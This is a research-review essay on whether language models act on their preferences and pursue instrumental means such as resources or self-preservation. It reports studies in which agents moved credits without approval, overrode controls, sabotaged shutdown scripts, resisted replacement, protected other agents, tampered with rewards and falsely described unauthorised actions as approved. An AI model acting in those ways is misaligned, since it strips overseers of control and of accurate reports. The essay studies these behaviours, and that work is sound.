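In the shutdown game, a model outputs only one digit. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of preferences on the kinds of things models do for users. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models from two companies they chose not to name. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 means exactly the same order.

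In separate conversations, a user then asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. Their recommendations correlated with their own preferences at .94 to .98, and at .80 to .91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, but the user's request acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and the researchers think this may have given the models permission to do so.

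These correlations are the strongest link between preference and behaviour in any of the studies, but the two questions are very similar, since a model that has already judged one charity better than another needs no further step to recommend it. The advice shows that the judgement carries over between conversations and can influence where users' money goes, but not that the model would do anything else to help the charity.

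The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of .57 to .83. They therefore treated users differently, but the refusals aren't obviously a means to anything, because declining to choose between two disfavoured charities does not send money to a favoured one.

To test the models on a task that took some work, the researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient if the answers were correct. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, and two showed no relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this was statistically significant in only one of two sets of questions. One of the two models that did better for preferred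 recipients had a rank correlation of .64, which measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose. That model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

The researchers also tested longer tasks. They gave the models tools and set them 53 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench, with donations going to each model's five most or five least preferred recipients. They found no significant differences between the two conditions, but they warn that the experiment was too small to detect minor ones. They had also kept the models' written reasoning to a minimum to measure automatic responses, so a model that needed to think about how its work would help a favoured charity had little chance to do so.

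### Preferred outcomes as prizes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more sensitive test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. For each model, they fitted a separate ranking in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them, and almost always placed saving more lives above saving fewer from the same group.

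The models then entered writing competitions with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry was judged the best. In one version that outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Everything else was the same. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing about the prizes, and could declare a tie.

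If models work harder for what they prefer, the entry written for the preferred outcome should usually win. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons to test whether anything else affected the quality of the writing.

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
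| Prize from the top third of the model's ranking | Prize from the bottom third | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prize from the top third | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Funding for a children's hospital, plus a plea to try hard | The same prize without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize, such as bioweapons research | Competition with no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

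A direct plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a prize the model preferred clearly improved it in none. The plea lengthened incident reports by about 66 words, and the prize lengthened them by less than two.

The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs with a preferred and a less preferred prize, leaving 3,865 with a winner. Even at the top of the interval, the entry for the preferred prize would have won only about 25% of all pairs and lost about 21%. An effect of that size could exist, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking.

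Pairs of prizes with a larger gap in utility did not produce a stronger effect overall, which is evidence against the explanation that the prizes weren't far enough apart. The 10% of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman traced this to the policy prizes, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, and no better than usual for those they ranked high. This resembles the result for harmful prizes. Models may be more ready to hold back when they object to an outcome than to make a special effort when they like one.

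### What could hide a preference

A reader asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could, in which case no prize would help. Zhou and Ackerman had checked this by comparing preferred prizes with the children's hospital prompt. A plea for effort easily improved on that prompt but the preferred prizes did not, so the models could have written better for those prizes than they did.

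This check matters because an expected-utility maximiser could also produce the null result for high and low prizes. If it lost nothing by writing well, it would write its best essay for any prize with even slightly positive utility, and it would work as hard to save one person as to save a thousand. Nearly all the prizes outside the policy area were good ones, so we should expect its essays for high and low prizes to be equally good. But it would already be doing its best, so pleading with it to try harder would not produce a better essay.

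Alternatively, a plea for maximum effort may tell a model what kind of writing the user wants, such as longer entries with more unusual words. If so, the model may already have been writing what it thought would win, but been wrong about the judges' tastes. Premise 3 of the numbered argument would then fail instead of premise 4. Zhou and Ackerman's design can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure what the models believed would win.

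Ceiling effects are a bigger problem for tests with right and wrong answers. Zhou and Ackerman chose writing tasks after finding that an emphatic plea didn't raise models' scores on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, apparently because models already do their best on those. They later tried offering preferred prizes on such tests and found no reliable effect. On one programming benchmark, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred prize, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% for none. These results add little evidence about whether models act on their preferences, since even a direct plea hadn't raised scores. The agentic tasks that Slama and colleagues used may have the same problem, because nobody checked whether anything in the prompt could improve performance on them.

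The models might also not have believed the prizes were real. When a reader raised this possibility, Ackerman gave two replies. The first was that harmful prizes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. This shows that the models took in the sentence about the prize, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to react to harmful requests, so a model could react to the mention of bioweapons without believing that a writing competition would pay for any. The second and better reply was that when models reasoned in writing, they seemed to take the scenario at face value far more often than they expressed suspicion.

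Zhou and Ackerman ran their main experiment with written reasoning turned off. When they repeated the essay task with it turned on, preferred prizes still made no difference. However, reasoning can also change the preferences, as Ajayi and colleagues found, and Mazeika has said that it makes models value lives in different countries much more equally. A model that reasons about its essay may therefore not have the same ranking that it gave when it answered at once. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because few models would conclude after reasoning that saving a thousand people was no better than saving one.

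Slama and colleagues suggest another explanation for the weak effects in their study. Developers train models very heavily to be helpful, and this may override any preference about who benefits. A model that had learned to do equally good work for everyone would perform the same whatever the prize, even if it preferred some prizes to others. In the writing competitions, however, a better essay would have helped the user as well as the preferred cause. The explanation therefore also requires that training makes models aim for a usual standard and exceed it only when asked.

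Slama and colleagues suggest, alternatively, that the preferences are learned associations. A model may have learned which causes people praise, and so rank them consistently, even if the ranking has little influence on what it does. They point out that the two explanations have different implications for safety, because a preference that training suppresses might reappear where the training is weaker. Testing models that have had no post-training, as a reader suggested to Ackerman, would be one way to distinguish the explanations. Ackerman agreed that this would be interesting but saw no reason to expect such models to be better at acting on their preferences.

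Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes should not be taken as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Their experiment supports this well for the models and prizes they tested. They did not test the most capable models of the time because of the cost, and they allow that preferences they did not measure might still drive behaviour. The result also does not mean that the models violated the instrumental principle, because better writing was at most a facilitative means to the prize and ranking an outcome highly is not the same as intending it.

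### Choosing between tasks

One reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* by Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) as evidence that researchers had already found preferences that drive behaviour. In that study, five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. Coding tasks tended to score high, and counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks. When they chose consistently, the chosen task's rating was on average 12 points higher than the other's. Ratings made before a task also correlated at 0.33 with another model's score for the quality of the work.

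Ackerman pointed out that this study compares different tasks, whereas the writing competitions keep the task the same and change only what depends on it. A model's motivation rating may partly be a forecast of how well it will do. A low rating for counting to a billion, for example, may simply reflect a prediction that it would fail. Nahum and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they asked models to break their ratings down, one of the two main components concerned mastery and fear and was closely related to overall motivation. They also stopped each model as soon as it had chosen a task and measured performance separately, so no run included both the choice and the work.

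In part of the study, the researchers did keep the task fixed, and added a sentence to the prompt that promised a $1,000 reward, threatened a loss or called the task pointless. Models reliably did worse after reading that their effort was futile or meaningless, but telling a model that there is "no point in trying hard" is very close to telling it not to try. The promise of money had mixed effects, while the threat of losing it consistently produced longer responses. However, the added sentences were the same for every model and weren't based on its own ranking of outcomes.

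In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out their choices. In one test, 20 models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. When choosing which questions to answer, the models avoided those where an honest reply would be unwelcome. They strongly preferred questions the researchers had written to draw out the sort of text models produce when free to write about anything.

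These choices have an immediate consequence that the model itself brings about. If a model dislikes sorting words into alphabetical order, it can do less of it by choosing five words instead of ten, and models often do. But Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and measure it by the choices themselves, so a model can hardly fail to act on its preferences, at least in the situation where they were measured. The experiment doesn't include the harder test of whether a model would take a further step for the same end, such as writing a program to do the sorting.

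### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers can also start with behaviour, rather than eliciting preferences first and looking for behaviour that matches them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) watched models play three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's. In one, players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. The researchers gave the models 24 characters to play, with different degrees of concern for their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also gave the same characters 15 established tests of preference.

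The models' choices in the tests did not consistently predict how they played. But when the researchers fitted a description of a model's preferences and habits to its play in one game, that description helped predict its choices in the others. The models' behaviour therefore had some consistency that the usual ways of asking about preferences had partly missed.

The fitted description allows for failures to take the best means. It includes how much weight the model gives to later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses without regard to value. The same move can have several causes. A model that takes too much from the shared resource may give little weight to the other players' outcomes, or it may give them weight but not look far enough ahead to predict that the resource will run out. If researchers assumed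 that the model always took the best means to its ends, they would have to interpret the mistake as selfishness.

Separating a model's preferences from its planning ability still depends on assumptions about how the model expects its partner to play, which Abels and colleagues need to work out what a move is worth. A model that expects a greedy partner may take more for itself even though it would prefer to share. If the researchers assume it expects a fairer partner, they could mistake this caution for selfishness or poor planning. The models' characters also came from the researchers' prompts, so the games show how well models act on priorities they are given, but provide much less evidence about whether they have priorities of their own.

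## How language models pursue convergent means in assigned tasks

A language model could fail to pursue the outcomes it ranks highest and still be good at finding means to the goals people give it. In the writing competitions, for example, offering models a prize they preferred made no difference to their essays, but pleading with them to make an effort did improve them. The convergence argument applies to any end that guides an agent's behaviour, wherever the end came from. A robot that fetches coffee only because someone told it to will still fail if it is switched off first, so it has the same reason to disable its off-switch as a robot that wants to deliver coffee.

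A model may therefore act on an assigned goal without acting on its elicited preferences, or the reverse. An assigned goal is less worrying than a lasting goal of the model's own because it usually ends with the task and the person who writes it can add limits in the same prompt. However, some tasks are long or open-ended.

A model may not adopt the goal that its prompt assigns. Better evidence that it has adopted the goal is that it finds other ways to reach it when its usual approach fails. Researchers can look for this by giving a model a task, tools and an obstacle.

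### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven jobs that an office or engineering team might give an AI agent. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to stop a team's cloud services from running out of credit. It could scale the services down and request an extension, or it could use a tool to move credits from another team without the finance department's usual approval. In others, it could override a maintenance control to keep rolling out software, or tamper with the scheduled shutdown of the machine it was using to analyse data. The prompts never suggested the shortcuts. A program scored the agent by checking the state of the files and services rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

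The researchers ran every model three times on eight versions of each job, for 1,680 runs in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The project's own web page for *Instrumental Choices* gives the rates for all ten models:

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, out of 168 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 6.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | 4.2% |
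| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% |

Google's two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for two, and both appear to be false alarms set off by commands that only read a file.

The shortcuts match two items on Bostrom's list fairly well. In 42 of the 86 cases, the agent gained resources such as credits or computing time. In another 42, it kept a machine, training run or software rollout going when it should have stopped. The other two involved hidden notes for future sessions. In most of the jobs, however, a service or process was at risk of being stopped, not the model itself.

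Each of the eight versions changes one feature of the job, which helps explain why the agents did this. The counts below are out of 210 runs.

| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is monitoring the work | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and nothing will carry over afterwards | 3 |
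| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The clearest evidence of means-ends reasoning comes from the two versions that permit the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it would help with the job and only once when it would not. A model that had only learned to associate such situations with moving credits or editing controls would be less likely to show this difference. The agents' progress notes are also consistent with means-ends reasoning. When AI models audited the 86 cases, they confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken for the task, and in 78 of those the agent had explicitly connected the shortcut to its objective.

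Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but this is weak evidence that they don't weigh the value of an end when choosing means. The official procedure still worked in that version, and agents completed the job in 98.9% of valid runs whenever the procedure worked, so the shortcut could barely improve their chance of success. A better test would combine critical stakes with a blocked procedure, but no version of the experiment did both.

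### When the rules block the task

The blocked version comes closest to testing the instrumental principle. The agent has an assigned end and can discover, by trying the official tools, that they will not achieve it. The shortcut is then the only way to finish. Blocking the procedure raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% in the baseline to 17.6%. The prohibition stayed the same, so the increase is what we would expect from agents that respond to whether a means is necessary.

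Agents still did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. This doesn't make them irrational, because an agent can also satisfy the principle by giving up the end. In one blocked run of the cloud-credit job, GPT-5.5 scaled down the services, requested an extension and found that it was still 500 credits short. It recorded that the incident needed further action, and explained that it had not moved another team's credits because that required the finance department's approval. GLM 5.1 faced the same shortfall, moved the credits and reported that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later.

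Both runs could come from agents that choose well by their own rankings. Suppose an agent values finishing the job at 10 points and breaking the policy at −4. When the official procedure is open, following it scores 10 and the shortcut scores 6, so the agent follows the procedure. When the procedure is blocked, stopping scores 0 and the shortcut still scores 6, so the agent takes the shortcut. For a second agent that values breaking the policy at −15, the shortcut scores −5, so it never takes the shortcut and stops when the procedure is blocked. The second agent is no worse than the first at taking means to its ends, but it cares more about a competing end, following its instructions.

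In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut later, as the first agent in this example did.

A small follow-up experiment supports the idea that competing ends explain much of the restraint. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues took the two Gemini models and the three jobs with the most shortcuts, and repeated the blocked version 18 times. The models took the shortcut in 13 runs. Each of three changes reduced that number to four. The first added a reminder to the prompt to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, and the second spelled out the relevant rule. The third gave the models an official way to record that they could not proceed, which counted as completing the job, and the other 14 runs with this change all ended with such a report. The changes made the rule more prominent or gave the models another way to succeed, but left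 the shortcut just as effective. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much more than Gemini 3 Flash, which still took the shortcut in ten of its 27 runs with these changes.

Some of the 173 runs without a shortcut may not have been rational decisions to stop, because the agent may not have realised the shortcut would work or may have lacked the skill to use it. The scoring doesn't record what each agent intended or believed, so it can't be used to identify violations of the principle.

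Some agents that took shortcuts also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the cost controls on a training run, decided that it had misread the rules, restored the controls and then saved its work by an approved method. In its final report, it claimed that it had avoided bypassing the controls. A false report could be a means of avoiding correction or the result of careless summarising, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

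### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on convergent means in assigned tasks concern shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown.

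Other researchers suspected that the instructions were unclear, since the user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown. They built a similar test, in which the right response to the warning was to ask for the next problem immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 7% of 1,000 runs when nobody had mentioned shutdown beforehand, and in 84% when the prompt told it to comply. It complied every time when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, even when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Under the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

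The original team had also tried stronger instructions, which reduced sabotage in most models without eliminating it. The exact wording seems to matter a lot. These results are still hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive for its own sake. The team never claimed to have found such a drive, and they too thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task.

This explanation fits the convergence argument fairly well. Avoiding shutdown is a means to finishing the maths if the model gives the maths priority, but it conflicts with a more important end if the prompt gives shutdown priority. In another test in the follow-up, the request to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers. By then staying on no longer served the task, just as it would not serve a coffee robot that had made its delivery, and all three models complied in every run.

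The argument then turned to how worrying this was. A researcher who worked on the follow-up distinguished a model that resists being shut down because that would interrupt its current task from one with a general tendency to preserve itself, which training might instil. He thought the experiments showed only the first. He argued that if people can set a model's goals in each session, they can also tell it to put human oversight before everything else. A critic answered that the risk would be much the same if a model had no lasting desire to survive but worked out in each session that staying on would help. The critic also doubted that people could write an instruction for every harmful means a capable system might think of.

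The critic seems right about what the convergence argument requires, since an end that lasts one session can make survival useful during that session. But the follow-up shows that both the end and its limits depended heavily on the prompt, at least for these models in this simple setting. Neither side's maths experiment could show whether a general instruction about oversight would work as well in a long, messy task.

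### Decisions about the agent itself

A more recent study, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested agents in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, pass its work to a replacement, report its own fault or give up some of its computing power. The study counted an agent as preserving itself if it acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 models, agents did so in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

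This rate is about five times the one in *Instrumental Choices*, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues also counted agents that openly argued for staying on, and they built many scenarios to put pressure on the agent. In 30% of the episodes they counted as self-preservation, the person still got the outcome they needed.

They also recorded whether agents justified self-preservation by citing their own fate or the task, and then weakened eight kinds of pressure one at a time. Only making the consequences milder reduced self-preservation that agents justified by their own fate, while four other changes reduced self-preservation that they justified by the task. This suggests that protecting the task explains only some of the behaviour. The evidence is limited because it relies on the reasons agents gave, which may not be what drove them.

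Overall, the agent blocked the required outcome in 24% of episodes when it faced deletion, but in only 12% when it faced restriction. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, a warning that nothing would carry over had no clear effect. This may be because Zhang and colleagues' agents could avert the threat by their decision, whereas most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* would only have helped to finish a job. An agent that takes means to its ends should respond to a threat mainly when it can help avert it.

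In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the tool log, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. An agent might do this to keep running without attracting attention. But an agent that is bad at carrying out its intentions would also say it was shutting down and then fail to call the shutdown tool. Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude general incompetence by not counting poor work across the whole task, but a single missed step is harder to interpret. When the agent must act to bring about the required outcome, a failure of premise 4 can look the same as a successful attempt at survival.

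Some protective behaviour doesn't seem to serve an assigned task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a team including the computer scientist Dawn Song found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI agent with which it had a history of friendly interactions. Song said that her team's prompts had not stressed the importance of completing any goal. If the other agent's survival did nothing for the task, the model was not protecting it as a means to that task. It may have valued the other agent's survival for some other reason, or imitated the loyalty that people show in stories. The same article reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which scheming for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts stopped emphasising goals, as we would expect if the assigned goal had caused it. The two results concern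 different behaviours, and acts of preservation may not all have the same cause.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it might make models more inclined to use whatever means produce them. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios that give a model an incentive to evade shutdown, copy itself, avoid monitoring, gain privileges or deceive people.

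Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same benchmark. The "Thinking" versions are further trained, partly by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering, while the "Instruct" versions answer directly. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with a short instruction telling the model either to protect its ability to finish the task or to be transparent and accept being overridden. A second model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a convergent means.

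| Model | Told to protect its ability to finish | Told to accept override |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The ending of the prompt had a very large effect, while the type of training had a small and inconsistent one. The Thinking version scored higher than the Instruct version in three of the four comparisons, but in one of those three the gap was only about one scenario. Every version of the prompt had an added ending, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do by default. A model that proposes evading shutdown after being told to minimise disruptions may also be following a hint more than reasoning from its goal.

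Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered once in the role of the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. They counted a pair of answers as biased if the model opposed the replacement in the first role and supported it in the second. Qwen3 30B Instruct gave biased answers in 76.6% of scenarios, and the Thinking version in 33.2%.

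The training may not explain that gap. The same trained model, Qwen3 8B, had a rate of 41.6% with its written reasoning turned on and 85.6% with it turned off. Similarly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 37.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 69.8% at its lowest. More reasoning seems to have reduced the bias regardless of how the model was trained.

A lower rate also does not mean that a model is worse at taking means to its ends. The assigned task was to judge which system the company should use, and defending the model's own position did not help with that. A model that argued for whichever system it was playing may have taken the role as an instruction to advocate for that system. Reasoning could have helped it focus on the assigned question instead.

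*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides more direct evidence about training. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train models on four games with hidden loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to use unwanted means when they are rewarded in training. This finding alone does not establish that the model will look for such means in new tasks, or that it will learn to resist shutdown when resisting has never earned it a reward.

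### When the means outlasts the end

An agent in a long task has to take up a means when it helps and drop it when it stops helping. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether four models from 2024 would drop a means once it had stopped helping. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and was assigned the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It was instructed to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, and then to switch back to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission shares once the fund reached a certain size.

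The researchers compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. They measured drift through action as the difference between the fractions of available money the two agents put into low-emission stocks. If the comparison agent invested 90% and the agent returning from the profit phase invested 60%, the drift score was 0.3. They measured drift through inaction as the extra fraction of its portfolio that the agent still held in high-emission companies at the end.

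Most agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares even after 64. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action, so they were more likely to leave the old shares unsold than to buy more of the wrong ones.

The agents seem to have drifted partly because they were continuing whatever pattern they saw in their own history. Further tests by Arike and colleagues point to this simpler explanation over the possibility that the agents came to value profit for its own sake. When the researchers kept the portfolio but erased the record of the agent's earlier actions, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced those actions with meaningless text, some agents began to drift more as the text accumulated, though the researchers call this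 second test only suggestive.

Not all of this drift violates the instrumental principle. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini usually described the competing goal or a mixture of the two, so low emissions may no longer have been its end.

The most reliable agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a better candidate. In the hardest setting, it also received simulated emails and news articles urging it to favour profit. After the longest profit phase, it had an inaction score of 0.72, meaning it had kept a large share of the high-emission investments. Yet it kept buying low-emission shares and never stated the wrong goal in any of its 240 runs. It apparently still had the assigned end, and it had been told that selling high-emission investments was part of achieving it. Unless it had lost track of that instruction or planned to sell later, it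 was neglecting a means it had reason to think necessary while pursuing the same end in other ways.

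## Whether more capable systems will be more instrumentally rational

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and convergence arguments are mostly about far more capable systems. Premise 4 could be true of later models even if it is false of the ones in these experiments. People who expect it to become true argue that an irrational system is worse at achieving its goals and so will try to become more rational, that training rewards success, and that customers will pay for agents that get things done.

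### Money pumps

Many arguments that capable agents will be rational start with a way to take money from an irrational agent. Suppose a café robot owns one of three coffee machines. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap its machine for one it prefers. It starts with machine A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The robot accepts every offer and ends up with its original machine and $3 less. After 100 rounds, it has lost $300.

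Philosophers call this a money pump. The betting equivalent is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Money pumps show that cyclic preferences are risky. A stronger claim is that an agent must maximise expected utility to be safe from exploitation.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) discusses some mathematical results that seem to support the ambitious conclusion. A representation theorem shows that an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, would make sense of it. One such theorem, by Bruno de Finetti, shows that an agent's stated probabilities expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee it loses money, if and only if those probabilities break the rules of probability.

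In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards. The theorems people usually cite show only that agents that obey certain axioms behave like expected-utility maximisers.

Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose a robot prefers fresh coffee to stale coffee but has no preference between either of them and tea. The robot isn't indifferent, because if it valued tea exactly as much as stale coffee, it would prefer fresh coffee to tea. It might swap fresh coffee for tea and then tea for stale coffee, which would leave it worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up the fresh coffee, it keeps the tea. A trader therefore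 can't exploit the robot this way, even though no single scale of value describes its preferences.

Even cyclic preferences need not lead to losses. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes a "resolute" chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. After choosing A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C, even though it prefers C. A café robot with this habit could refuse the trade that completes the cycle.

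### Would a system repair itself?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argues that AI systems will want to be rational. Departures from expected-utility maximisation waste resources that would help with almost any goal, so a system that can modify itself has a reason to eliminate those departures. If he is right, we don't have to assume that advanced systems satisfy premise 4, because they will make themselves satisfy it.

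But the argument already relies on a weaker version of the premise. The money pump works only because the robot acts on its preferences, paying $1 whenever it sees a machine it likes better. A robot that ranked the machines in a circle but never traded would keep its money. Repairing the fault is also a means to the robot's ends, so the robot will do it only if it tends to take such means. Similarly, someone who knows that revising would help but doesn't do it may also know that better habits would help and still not form them.

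So Omohundro's argument can explain how an agent with some instrumental rationality would gain more, but not how an agent with none would acquire it. This could still be important, because an agent that acts on only some of the useful means it recognises may eventually correct that fault in itself, and the correction could last. If it has a 10% chance each month of making a lasting correction, it has a 98% chance of making one within three years. This assumes that the agent persists, can recognise the fault and can change itself. A language model in ordinary use can't retrain itself, and its developers decide which faults to fix.

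The repair also has to be worth the effort. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales considers a simple argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and avoiding exploitation requires acting that way. He concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model such systems.

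But an agent can be exploitable without anyone ever exploiting it. If the café robot expects to meet one such trader in its lifetime and lose $3, it shouldn't spend $50 to fix its preferences. It has much more reason to fix faults that harm it every day. Neglecting useful means is probably a fault of this kind, since it makes an agent worse at nearly everything it tries to do. Self-repair therefore supports premise 4 better than it supports the claim that advanced systems will have perfectly coherent preferences.

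### What training selects for

Training can make a system instrumentally rational even if it has no goal of being rational. Reinforcement learning rewards success, which depends largely on taking effective means. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce the Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing this process quantitatively and working out which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common.

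*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is over one round of training is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces that attempt. The bars denote averages, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts that show the trait get more reinforcement than others.

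Suppose a model checks its code in half of its attempts. It succeeds 80% of the time when it checks and 60% when it doesn't, and training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success. The average reinforcement is 0.7 and the covariance between checking and reinforcement is 0.05, so one round of training raises the rate of checking by 0.05/0.7, or about 7 percentage points, to 57%. If the success rates stay the same, the model will check its code about 95% of the time after ten rounds.

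*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simple simulation in which reward depends only on an action's quality, and a separate trait correlates with quality but has no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

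Training should therefore strengthen checking, planning, persistence and other traits that help models succeed. But it can't directly strengthen a tendency to disable off-switches if no training attempt involves an off-switch. Whether training makes premise 4 true of unusual means depends on what the model learns from ordinary ones. It might learn thousands of separate habits, such as running the tests before submitting code, or it might learn to work out what would help and then do it.

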